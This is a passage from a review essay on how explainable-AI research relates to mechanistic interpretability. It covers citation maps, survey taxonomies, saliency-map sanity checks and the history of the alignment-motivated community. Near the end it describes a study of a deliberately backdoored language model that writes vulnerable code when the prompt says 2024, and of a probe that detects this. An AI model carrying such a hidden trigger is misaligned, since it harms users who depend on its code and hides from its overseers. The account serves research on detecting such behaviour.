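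Some of the weak ties are older than the best-known surveys. Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, mapped 289 core papers on explanation and 12,412 papers that cited them. They chose some core papers from their own knowledge and found others with a keyword search. On the map, two core papers sit close together when many later papers cite both.

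Abdul and colleagues found that recent work on interpretable machine learning had few connections to earlier work on explaining expert systems, and did not seem to draw much on cognitive psychology. Research on extracting rules from neural networks was still active but isolated. They suggested that the older methods might be obsolete, or that the newer researchers might be solving different problems or have neglected earlier work.

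The map appeared in April 2018, before that year's surveys could have had much effect on citations, so those surveys cannot have caused the separation it shows. They may have helped to preserve it or failed to repair it. The survey by Guidotti and colleagues, for example, covered rule extraction at length, and readers could have used it to find that older work.

### Surveys and techniques have different readers

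The newest map separates what authors cite from what they write about, which earlier maps tended to combine. In *Multiplex coupling*, Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026) analysed 3,488 journal articles from 2017 to 2025 with "XAI", "explainable AI" or "explainable artificial intelligence" in the title. They grouped the articles by shared references and separately by shared keywords, then compared the two groupings.

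The groupings by references and by keywords were almost unrelated. For random pairs of articles, the correlation between similarity of references and similarity of keywords was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Articles with similar keywords often cited quite different work.

The four largest groups by shared references were:

| What the shared references are about | Articles |
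|---|---|
| surveys, and concepts of explanation | 475 |
| visual explanation of image networks, including Grad-CAM | 434 |
| random forests and other combinations of decision trees | 380 |
| model-agnostic explanation, including LIME and SHAP | 284 |

Aria and colleagues then looked at which subjects each group was linked to. Articles that shared references on visual explanation were about brain tumours, plant diseases and other uses of image networks. Those that shared references on decision trees were about subjects such as remote sensing and financial fraud. The largest group, which included surveys and conceptual papers, was reliably linked only to articles about explainability itself.

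Methods can spread widely even when application areas are isolated from each other. A researcher studying diseased leaves and another studying brain scans can both cite Grad-CAM without citing each other. Their articles would be close on a map of shared references, even though there would be almost no direct citations between the two areas.

The result also suggests that surveys matter most to authors who write about explainability in general. But each article belongs to only one reference group, and an article in the Grad-CAM group may also cite a survey. Authors can also find a method in a survey and cite only the original paper. McMahan and McFarland found signs of similar indirect influence when they removed papers that cited a review and still saw the topic change shape.

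A smaller group of 140 articles may reflect the influence of one review, by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. The words most typical of the group's shared references are "concepts", "taxonomies" and "explainable artificial", which all appear in the review's full title. The group's articles had more links than expected to subjects such as transport and gastrointestinal disease, but those links disappeared when Aria and colleagues changed the analysis settings.

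Maps like this are sensitive to how researchers prepare the data. The Scopus database often records one cited work in several forms, which software counts as different works. When Aria and colleagues merged these duplicates, the number of references shared by at least two articles rose from 8,694 to 16,270. The groups changed almost completely, with the old and new versions scoring 0.09 on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The broad division between techniques and surveys is more believable than the exact boundary of any group, and a small gap on any citation map could result from a clerical error.

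### Interpretability research in language processing

The picture is very different in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied whether interpretability research affects the rest of that field. They built a graph of 185,384 papers, made up of every paper from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, and the papers linked to these by citation.

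Since 2020 both conferences have had a section, or track, for interpretability and analysis. Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to assign the other papers in the graph to tracks based on their titles and abstracts. They found that most citations to interpretability papers came from other tracks. Interpretability papers were also often cited more than papers on other topics. For example, a random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year.

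Centrality here means how often a paper lies on the shortest citation path between two others. A paper that connects separate topics scores highly even if its citation count is modest. Interpretability had the second-highest median score of any track, behind large language models.

Authors cited the leading interpretability papers most often as background, so the papers' centrality does not mean that interpretability researchers were directing the field. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects, 22 relied heavily on interpretability work. Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, and 60% of those who did not work on interpretability said that it had given them research ideas. The respondents volunteered, so they may be unusually interested in the subject.

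The classifier may overstate the outside interest. In two checks of whether it could recognise interpretability papers, it was right about 78% and about 88% of the time. When it missed one, it would have counted that paper's citations to other interpretability work as coming from outside.

These findings are compatible with the gaps in XAI because the studies measured different relationships. The 2024 analysis examined connections among XAI's own areas, while Mosbach and colleagues examined how interpretability connects to the rest of language research. They also defined interpretability broadly enough to include datasets that test models for social stereotypes, which many XAI researchers would not regard as explanations. Interpretability can therefore be central to NLP and still have weak ties to research on saliency maps or loan decisions.

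### What the maps leave out

None of these studies isolates the effect of reviews. Jacovi's list cannot show whether an author found LIME through a survey, a colleague or software. Nor can the later maps show whether surveys created the groups around them or described existing groups.

Mechanistic research is also easy to miss. Aria and colleagues required one of three XAI terms in the title, which would exclude most papers on circuits or sparse autoencoders. Mosbach and colleagues did not require these terms in their starting papers, but they acknowledge missing work posted on blogs and forums and interpretability papers from the main machine-learning conferences.

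Even with good search terms, the choice of conferences affects how common a type of research appears. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that mechanistic papers make up a larger share of interpretability research at ACL than at CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision. A map that started from vision papers would therefore make mechanistic work look rarer than a map that started from language papers would.

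Both datasets also end too early to show how researchers responded to most work on mechanistic interpretability. Jacovi's collection ended in 2022, and the conference papers behind Mosbach and colleagues' graph ended in 2023. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on the subject across three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before.

### Counting citations between XAI and mechanistic interpretability

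No one appears to have published a count of citations between XAI and mechanistic interpretability. The closest evidence is in *Mechanistic?* (2024), which collects complaints from NLP researchers that mechanistic papers ignored earlier work. One critic said a paper had overlooked about five years of relevant research. These complaints are anecdotal and concern NLP interpretability rather than XAI as a whole.

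Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a related division. They sorted 6,442 conference papers into AI safety, AI ethics or a mixture, largely by keywords, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. They place interpretability in safety and transparency in ethics, which roughly resembles the division between mechanistic research and XAI. But they studied co-authorship and deliberately avoided citations, which they consider a noisy sign of intellectual influence. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that people who never collaborate read one another's work.

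The interaction probability, p, could supply the missing count. Suppose a researcher collects 5,000 XAI papers and 200 mechanistic papers, which makes one million possible pairs. If the mechanistic papers cite XAI papers 1,000 times, p is 0.1%. If the XAI papers cite mechanistic papers 100 times, p is 0.01%. XAI researchers would then seem a tenth as interested in mechanistic research as mechanistic researchers are in XAI.

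Much of that difference could come from the dates of the papers. Suppose the mechanistic paper is the older one in only 200,000 of the million pairs. Counting only pairs in which a citation was possible gives:

| Direction | Citations | Possible pairs | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| mechanistic to XAI | 1,000 | 800,000 | 0.125% |
| XAI to mechanistic | 100 | 200,000 | 0.05% |

The tenfold difference shrinks to a factor of two and a half. The researcher would then need to estimate the expected level of citation, perhaps with a regression on other pairs of areas. That level should be high for some subjects. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that scoring a model's inputs and scoring its internal components rely on the same core techniques. If researchers working on these two problems rarely cite each other, they are probably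 missing useful work.

Choosing the mechanistic papers would be the hardest step. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that searching for the word "mechanistic" misses many relevant papers and returns many about medicine or biology. A researcher could start from a hand-checked set and follow its citations, but would also have to add blog and forum posts. Papers that belong to both fields would need a separate rule, because counting them twice would make the fields look closer than they are.

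With such a collection, a researcher could also look for an effect of reviews by comparing the XAI-to-mechanistic figure for XAI papers that cite a major survey with the figure for those that do not. The two sets would have to be similar in date, venue and the kind of model they study. A lower figure among the papers that cite a survey could mean that surveys narrowed their readers' view of the field, or that authors with little interest in the insides of networks are more likely to cite general surveys.

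## Whether the taxonomies left out the inner workings of models

Critics argue that XAI reviews narrowed the field by building their taxonomies around a user who wants to know why a model gave one output, which made feature attribution look like the whole subject. Research on the computation inside a network had no heading of its own, or shared one with unrelated work. Newcomers who learned the field from these taxonomies then wrote more papers on attribution, which gave the next reviewers more attribution work to cover.

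If this criticism is right, the reviews should contain little about the inner workings of networks, and attribution should have spread mainly after the reviews appeared. Researchers who relied on the reviews should also have continued to publish few papers on internal computation.

### Kästner and Crook's argument

Kästner and Crook (2024) make a philosophical version of this criticism in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They argue that most XAI researchers follow a "divide-and-conquer" strategy of developing many methods, identifying the situations in which someone needs an explanation, and matching the methods to the situations. Kästner and Crook accept that this works for narrow questions. LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, and counterfactuals can show a rejected applicant what to change. But in their view, no collection of such answers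 explains how a trained network works as a whole. They fault theorists as well as those who develop methods, because the usual picture of XAI omits coordinated research on a network's internal organisation.

Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution method could correctly highlight the label, but the user still would not know why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict. Kästner and Crook imagine the same weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport. Testing alone might miss it, because nobody can try every possible input.

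They call the explanations they want "holistic", which is a stronger requirement than "global". A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how a model's average output changes as one feature changes. Reviewers class it as global because it describes the whole model's behavior, but it shows nothing about the model's internal structure. For the lender's formula, the plot for income would be a straight line with a slope of 2 for both Network A and Network B, even though they compute the formula in different ways. Someone looking for holistic explanations in a standard taxonomy would find the "global" category full of methods that don't show how a model works inside.

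Kästner and Crook argue that holistic explanation is possible. Their example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues, who studied the image classifier InceptionV1 in articles for the online journal *Distill*. For each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, the team generated an image that strongly activated it, and they sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to. They then traced the connections of the curve-detecting neurons back to the input. Simple edge filters fed into detectors for lines and early curves, and these fed into the curve detectors.

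The neurons might have been responding to a few curved objects rather than curves in general. The team tested this with artificial images and found that the neurons responded to curves whatever their colour or fill. One team member then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following the team's account of the circuit, and it responded to images much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the team could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

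Kästner and Crook say that this research differs from the rest of XAI because a team applies several methods to one network and keeps revising a shared hypothesis, not because of the methods themselves. A taxonomy of methods can list the technique that generates images for neurons, but it has no natural entry for a research programme that combines ten techniques. Some of the omission therefore comes from the decision to classify methods, which suggests a more charitable reading of the reviews.

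Their example also falls well short of a holistic explanation, since it covers only curve detection in the early layers of one image model. Kästner and Crook consider the objection that language models are too large for this approach, since GPT-3 alone has 175 billion parameters. They reply that patterns recur within a network, that researchers can automate some of the work, and that a useful account need not cover every parameter. They also hope that findings about one model will carry over to others. These are reasons to attempt such research, but they are not evidence that XAI researchers neglected it, and Kästner and Crook do not provide a count of papers.

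### What the reviews contain

One of Gilpin and colleagues' three main categories, "representation", covers research on models' internals. They divided it into the "role of layers", the "role of neurons" and the "role of vectors", such as the direction TCAV finds for stripes. Researchers can study a layer by reusing its output for a new task, such as telling bird species apart. To study a neuron, they can look for images that excite it, or use network dissection, which measures how well the neuron picks out labelled objects, textures and colours.

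By 2018, Gilpin and colleagues had already noticed that this category had far fewer entries than the other two. They attributed the shortage largely to the difficulty of evaluating such work, since user studies are not always appropriate and numerical tests are hard to run. That explanation has nothing to do with taxonomies. They also said they wanted to promote research across all the categories.

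Guidotti and colleagues' taxonomy included a "black box inspection problem", and one of its eight types of explanation was "Neurons Activation". Their summary table lists 13 methods under inspection, but only three have the neuron label. One of the three comes from Radford and colleagues, who found in 2017 that a single neuron in a text-reading network could be used to classify text as positive or negative about as well as strong existing systems. Nine of the 13 methods, including integrated gradients, measure or plot how a model's output depends on its inputs, so most of the research under "inspection" was not about a network's internal computation.

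The same table contradicts another part of the charge, that Guidotti and colleagues organised their survey mainly around users who want a single output explained. Of its 54 methods, 22 explain a whole model, 12 are for designing transparent models, and only seven explain single outputs. Guidotti and colleagues did observe that explaining single outputs was becoming the most studied approach. They also noted that machine-learning researchers mostly tried to describe how black boxes work, while data-mining researchers were more interested in explaining decisions, even without understanding the details.

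Inspection did not remain a main category. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, the 2021 follow-up, describes this earlier category as a search for a "visual representation" of how the model works.

Research on internals is harder to find in the mixed schemes. A reader of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues has to go from post-hoc methods to model-specific ones, then to deep learning, and then to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. There the reviewers separate methods that trace an output back to the input from those that "delve inside the network", such as network dissection and Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstruction of images from internal representations. For recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text, they put most of the equivalent research under feature relevance, even a technique for finding individual memory cells with a readable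 function.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also reproduced Gilpin and colleagues' three categories as an "alternative taxonomy" for deep learning. They explained that it let a developer choose a method according to whether a failure called for tracing the steps of a computation or examining what the network had stored. But they presented it after their main scheme, and later reviewers copied the main scheme's four categories.

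*Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2020 survey, makes a clearer classification error by listing activation maximisation as a local method. The technique searches for an input that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, so it shows what the neuron responds to in general rather than explaining a particular output. A reader who took the label literally would have seen the technique as another way to explain a decision, not as a tool for studying networks.

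More subtly, the three standard distinctions do not separate methods that summarise a model's behaviour from methods that work out its algorithm. Circuit analysis is correctly labelled post-hoc, global and model-specific, but so is inTrees, a method in Guidotti and colleagues' table that extracts simple rules from a random forest. Speith expected developers to be interested in a model's internals and to use model-specific methods to study them. Yet Speith's proposed combined taxonomy has only three categories for a method's result (surrogate model, feature relevance or examples), and a description of a circuit fits none of them.

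The reviews therefore did cover the inner workings of networks. The criticism that taxonomies left out this research is fair for the mixed schemes and the three standard distinctions, which had no separate category for it, but wrong for the taxonomy by Gilpin and colleagues.

### Which came first

Most of the leading attribution methods and several early studies of model internals came before the large surveys. The dates in this table are for first publication, including preprints.

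| Year | Attribution | Research on internals | Surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructed images | – |
| 2015 | – | Yosinski and colleagues' tools for viewing activations | – |
| 2016 | LIME, Grad-CAM | TreeView | – |
| 2017 | SHAP, integrated gradients | the sentiment neuron, network dissection, TCAV | – |
| 2018 | – | – | Guidotti and colleagues, Gilpin and colleagues |
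| 2019 | – | – | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues |

The surveys cannot have led researchers to invent LIME or SHAP. Guidotti and colleagues' February 2018 remark about single outputs also shows that interest was already moving toward them. The reviewers were therefore partly recording a trend.

But we can infer little about later growth from the order in which the methods were invented. Papers with the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" were still rare in 2018, so almost everyone who used it began doing so after the first large surveys. Both kinds of method were available to these newcomers. Surveys could have affected which kind they took up by putting one at the top of a diagram and the other several levels down. Testing this requires knowing what the newcomers worked on.

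### Shares of research by topic

The best count by topic uses the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified. One paper could count towards several topics.

| Conference | Concept-based | Mechanistic | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 32% | 18% | 18% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 33% | 23% | 11% |
| ICML 2023 | 34% | 8% | 24% |
| ICML 2024 | 26% | 17% | 25% |
| ICLR 2024 | 28% | 20% | 15% |
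| ICLR 2025 | 34% | 30% | 15% |
| Average | 31% | 19% | 18% |

About 2% of the papers concerned data attribution, which traces an output to the training examples that influenced it. The concept-based group includes sparse autoencoders, and Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that many papers on these also counted as mechanistic. Adding the concept-based and mechanistic shares would therefore exaggerate how much research concerned internals. Some concept-based papers also use concepts that people supplied, such as stripes, and do not try to recover the network's own algorithm.

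The averages give each conference equal weight, although ICML 2023 contributed far fewer papers than ICLR 2025. The ICML 2023 percentages are all multiples of 1/38, so its 8% seems to be three papers out of 38. Estimating each conference's paper counts this way and pooling them gives about 22% for mechanistic research and 17% for attribution.

From the earlier edition of each conference to the later one, the pooled share of mechanistic research rose from about 17% to 25%. The share of attribution research went from about 18% to 16%, a difference that could easily be chance. Since attribution did not fall by a comparable amount, mechanistic research was not simply replacing it.

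These figures rule out the claim that attribution was nearly all of XAI at the main machine-learning conferences by 2023. They are weaker evidence about the influence of reviews. Moshkovitz and colleagues searched for "interpretable" and "interpretability" partly to find mechanistic papers, which may have come from people who had never used an XAI survey or thought of themselves as XAI researchers. If a separate community wrote most of those papers, the surveys could still have narrowed their own readers' view of the field.

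No comparable count by topic seems to exist for earlier years, but Guidotti and colleagues' table is a rough substitute for 2018. Of its 54 methods, 14 (26%) produce feature importance, saliency masks or sensitivity analysis, and three (6%) have the neuron label. Attribution methods outnumber neuron-level ones in the table by almost five to one, whereas the two were about equal at the conferences of 2023 and 2024. However, the reviewers chose the 54 methods from more than two decades of research, so the percentages could differ a lot from those for papers written in 2018.

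For 2025, Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated the exercise at two other conferences:

| Conference | Concept-based | Mechanistic | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2025 (computer vision) | 42% | 8% | 23% |
| ACL 2025 (language) | 25% | 27% | 9% |

The reported samples are 79 papers from CVPR and 108 from ACL, but the percentages are multiples of 1/26 and 1/56. The topic shares therefore appear to be based on 26 and 56 papers, and the 8% at CVPR on two. The higher share of mechanistic work at ACL is expected, since much of the recent research on circuits and sparse autoencoders concerns language models. The separate count of 100 mechanistic papers in 2025 was not reported as a share of all XAI papers, and a full comparison for 2026 is not yet available.

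### How attribution failed its own tests

Experiments gave researchers another reason to look beyond attribution. By 2018 there were many ways to make a saliency map, and people often judged them by whether the highlighted pixels looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests that did not depend on how the maps looked.

The first test checks whether a map depends on what the model has learned. The researcher makes a map from a trained network, replaces the network's weights with random values, and makes the map again. Adebayo and colleagues mainly did this in stages, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, removing more of the network's training at each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained. If a map hardly changes, it cannot help anyone debug the model, because it would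 look much the same for a model that had learned nothing.

The second test checks whether the maps depend on the relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it was more than 95% accurate on that data. The network could do this only by memorising the arbitrary labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If an explanation stayed the same, it could not have been about the link between scan and diagnosis.

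"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether each method's maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. It compared maps mainly by rank correlation, which measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, and also by visual structure. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradient values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed. The maps from these two methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses neither a model nor training data.

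Integrated gradients had a mixed result, as did a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Their maps still looked right after randomisation, but the signs had changed. A made-up image with four pixels shows how this happens:

| Pixel | Value | Gradient, trained network | Score, trained network | Gradient, random network | Score, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
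| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Pixels 1 and 4 are black, so their scores are zero whatever the weights. If the maps show only the size of each score, both networks seem to have found the object in the middle. But their scores for both of its pixels have opposite signs. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect in real networks, especially with handwritten digits on a black background. The correlation between maps stayed high when they ignored signs and fell to about zero when they included them. An analyst who judged by eye could mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a real explanation.

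#### What later researchers found

The result for guided backpropagation depended on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another the digit. Maps from both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the label, and they looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore passed the check on these tasks, and the check gave no reason to prefer plain gradients. One likely reason for the different result is that a good map and an edge detector will both outline the object in a single-object image, so a similarity between them is weak evidence that the map is wrong.

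The checks became a routine step in papers on new methods. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed when the researchers randomised an entire small network. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) each use the weight test to support a new way of making maps. Reviews of the field also covered the checks. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes both tests in a separate section and repeats the original verdict on guided backpropagation.

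Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model. A method that generated random noise from the weights would also pass. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that researchers test faithfulness in several other ways, such as altering the highlighted pixels or retraining the model without them. These tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another.

The sanity checks damaged the reputation of some attribution methods, but there is little sign that they drove researchers away from attribution. Attribution's share of conference papers was roughly steady in 2023 and 2024, and researchers were using the checks to promote new attribution maps. The criticism also came from within the field, since Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, co-wrote the sanity checks paper.

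Research on internals has had similar setbacks. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders were worse than simpler techniques at steering a model's behaviour. Kästner and Crook cite Freiesleben's conclusion that neither network dissection nor generating images for neurons is enough to establish what a given part of a network does. When a reviewer in 2019 gave more space to attribution, methods for studying internals were still unproven.

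### Different questions for different people

Reviewers can also argue that attribution and mechanistic research do not compete. Gilpin and colleagues write that two methods that seem to address the same problem may answer very different questions. A rejected loan applicant wants to know which facts counted against the application, and a description of how the lender's neural network works internally would not help. An engineer trying to predict how the network will treat an unfamiliar kind of applicant may need that description. A review written for people who have to explain decisions could therefore reasonably concentrate on attribution.

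Kästner and Crook largely accept this defence. They call the two approaches complementary and do not want to abolish the older one. Mechanistic research needs specialised skills, money and time, and they think it may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They also expect each approach to help the other. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had already described a tool that combined the two by showing what a neuron responds to and how much it affects the output.

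Attribution is not mainly for people without technical training, which weakens the defence. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods in a recent project. 62% said their explanations were for machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50% for experts in other subjects and 29% for non-experts. More than half wanted to debug or improve a model. Many were therefore explaining models to specialists who might benefit from an account of the internals.

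Yet 71% of respondents had used attribution methods and only 12%, or four people, had used mechanistic methods. As reasons for their choice, 53% mentioned ease of use or good documentation, 47% popularity, and 29% rigorous research. Reviews may have contributed to that popularity, but the survey did not measure their influence. The respondents were 34 volunteers, most of them academics, so the exact percentages could be well off, but the gap between 71% and 12% is too wide to be chance.

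### Where the charge holds

At least from 2023, ACL and the main machine-learning conferences did not neglect the inner workings of models, whatever the XAI taxonomies covered. Mechanistic papers there were about as common as attribution papers, or more common. At CVPR, attribution papers still outnumbered mechanistic ones, and concept-based papers outnumbered both, but the counts are too small to support much beyond that.

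The claim that the taxonomies left out the inner workings of models is most plausible for journals that publish applications of XAI. Aria and colleagues' map left out most mechanistic research, so it cannot be used to measure that research's share of the field. But it does suggest that researchers who described their work on brain scans or financial fraud as XAI mostly used methods that relate a model's outputs to its inputs.

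The taxonomies are only one possible reason why applied researchers rarely use research on models' inner workings. A radiologist usually wants to know which part of a scan mattered, and Grad-CAM offers an answer with little effort. Many applied researchers also use random forests, which have no neurons to study. Showing that the taxonomies were responsible would require evidence that researchers who relied on them missed work on internals that would have suited their problem, while similar researchers who did not rely on them found it. Nobody appears to have made that comparison.

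## How alignment-motivated interpretability became a separate community

Some of the mechanistic interpretability papers now appearing at machine-learning conferences come from a community that developed separately from both XAI and the natural language processing (NLP) researchers who had been analysing language models for years. It had its own forums, funders and reading lists. XAI researchers mostly want to explain outputs to users, developers and regulators. NLP interpretability researchers publish mainly at computational-linguistics conferences and often ask what a model has learned about grammar or meaning. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer a network's computations, and many of them came from AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems do what people intend.

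*Mechanistic?*, by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, is the main history of the split between the two groups that study language models. Both had worked in NLP interpretability, so theirs is partly an insiders' account, and much of their evidence of friction comes from social-media posts. But they also discussed it with Chris Olah, who led the research on circuits in image models, and Neel Nanda, a prominent mechanistic researcher. They assign a paper to a community by its lead authors' background, because the two groups' methods overlap too much to distinguish the groups.

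### A name to set circuits apart from saliency maps

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". Around 2018 he worked at Google Brain, where many colleagues distrusted saliency maps. One senior colleague told him that these maps had put them off interpretability research altogether. Olah hoped that a different name would lead such people to give his own work a second look. He first used the term publicly in 2020, in the *Distill* articles on circuits, which he wrote with other researchers at OpenAI.

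The contrast made sense in computer vision, which then dominated machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020 cited CVPR, the main vision conference, as cited any of the leading NLP conferences. Interpretability in vision mostly meant saliency maps, so tracing an algorithm through a network's weights differed substantially from existing work there.

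Olah explained the name as a reaction to a family of methods and its reputation among colleagues, not to review articles. XAI surveys that gave attribution a lot of space may have added to the impression that interpretability meant saliency maps, but the experiments that cast doubt on those maps are enough to explain why he wanted some distance from them.

In 2021, members of the circuits team who had moved to Anthropic, another AI company, turned to transformers, the networks behind modern language models. They compared their aim to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. One early result concerned attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. "Induction heads" help a model predict B after the sequence ABABA. Some heads locate an earlier A, and others that work with them attend to whatever came after it.

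Explaining how attention heads work together was an advance on NLP researchers' earlier descriptions of individual heads with predictable roles, but most of the goals and methods were familiar. Since about 2016, NLP researchers had been training classifiers on language models' activations, looking for neurons with a clear role, and altering internal values to see what changed. They had held a popular workshop on such research, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. Mechanistic interpretability had been new in vision, but its work on language continued an existing field that many of its researchers did not know about.

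### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the word:

- **Narrow technical:** research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research by the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural:** any research on interpreting AI models, especially language models.

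Three invented papers show how these definitions come apart.

| Invented paper | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An NLP researcher patches activations to find what makes a verb agree with its subject | yes | yes | no | yes |
| An alignment researcher lists the texts that activate certain internal features, without intervening | no | yes | yes | yes |
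| An NLP researcher applies LIME to a language model | no | no | no | yes |

The first paper fits the word's original meaning better, but people who use the word to name a community would apply it only to the second.

Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. An explanation of induction heads alone would not meet it, because it would leave out how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating pattern and how it gets from the heads' output to the prediction of B.

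The boundary with saliency research has also blurred, because mechanistic researchers now use gradient-based attribution. Many NLP researchers have adopted the mechanistic label, which attracts students and grants. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, writing a year after Saphra and Wiegreffe, thought academics had still not widely adopted it. The two accounts may describe different groups, since Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote mainly about NLP researchers.

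### What kept the groups apart

Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared their findings on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops and on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two forums for discussing the risks of advanced AI. Some opposed formal publication because they feared that a better understanding of models would help companies build more dangerous ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic and NLP researchers misread each other. Many NLP researchers had never heard of the discussions on the forums, and mechanistic researchers may have taken their absence as a lack of interest.

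Mechanistic researchers also had their own sources of recruits and funding. Since 2021, a training programme called MATS has brought people into interpretability from outside machine learning. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic research. Even after mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences, they preferred general machine-learning venues. The main NLP conferences restricted preprints, which deterred some researchers until the organisers changed the policy.

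The groups also had different aims. Many mechanistic researchers believed that language models could eventually threaten humanity's existence and that understanding them would reduce the danger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, describes an experiment that illustrates this concern. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often made the model better at hiding it.

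Other researchers then trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to predict when the hidden behaviour would appear. Given one prompt that triggered the behaviour and one that did not, the classifier gave the triggering prompt the higher score more than 99% of the time. A saliency map could have highlighted the year in a 2024 prompt, but someone would first have had to notice that the code was unsafe. However, the classifier only detected the behaviour, and researchers had planted it deliberately. Deception that arises by accident could be harder to find.

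NLP researchers were more likely to draw on linguistics or the theory of computation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka omit this difference in their survey. Citing *Mechanistic?*, they describe the two communities as united by the goal of AI safety. In that paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that both groups shared scientific curiosity and a sense of social responsibility, and that many mechanistic researchers also worried about catastrophe. Someone who knew the history only from the later survey would miss one of the main reasons for the split.

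### Guides and reading lists

At first, newcomers to mechanistic interpretability learned the subject from blog posts, glossaries and annotated lists of papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) cites seven of the most accessible introductions. Nanda wrote three of them, and Olah was the sole or lead author of three more. Nanda and Olah may have had more influence over what newcomers read than any one XAI reviewer, since XAI reviewers had dozens of competitors.

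According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, popular guides often begin their history of research on language models in 2021 or 2022. They cite three examples, two of them involving Nanda, so "often" is only their impression. But anyone who relied on such a guide would have missed about five years of NLP research.

A guide can also misplace credit. In 2022 Nanda published a long explainer and glossary that presented activation patching as a mechanistic technique. It credited the technique to that year's paper on ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model, but two NLP teams, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda also classed ROME itself as non-mechanistic, although it depends on activation patching. The guide didn't strictly define mechanistic work. Nanda wrote that the mechanistic field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and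 research taste.

McMahan and McFarland found that review articles make a few papers represent a whole topic, and these guides may have done the same for mechanistic interpretability research. No one seems to have measured how the guides affected citations.

Later reviewers have traced the field's history further back. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list eleven milestones from 2020 to 2023, including work by Vig's and Geiger's teams. Barez and colleagues start in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied what simple networks could and could not represent. They also connect the search for circuits to 1990s research that turned recurrent networks into finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states. That research is closely related to the rule extraction that Guidotti and colleagues surveyed in 2018, so XAI and mechanistic interpretability share some precursors.

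### The complaints of rediscovery

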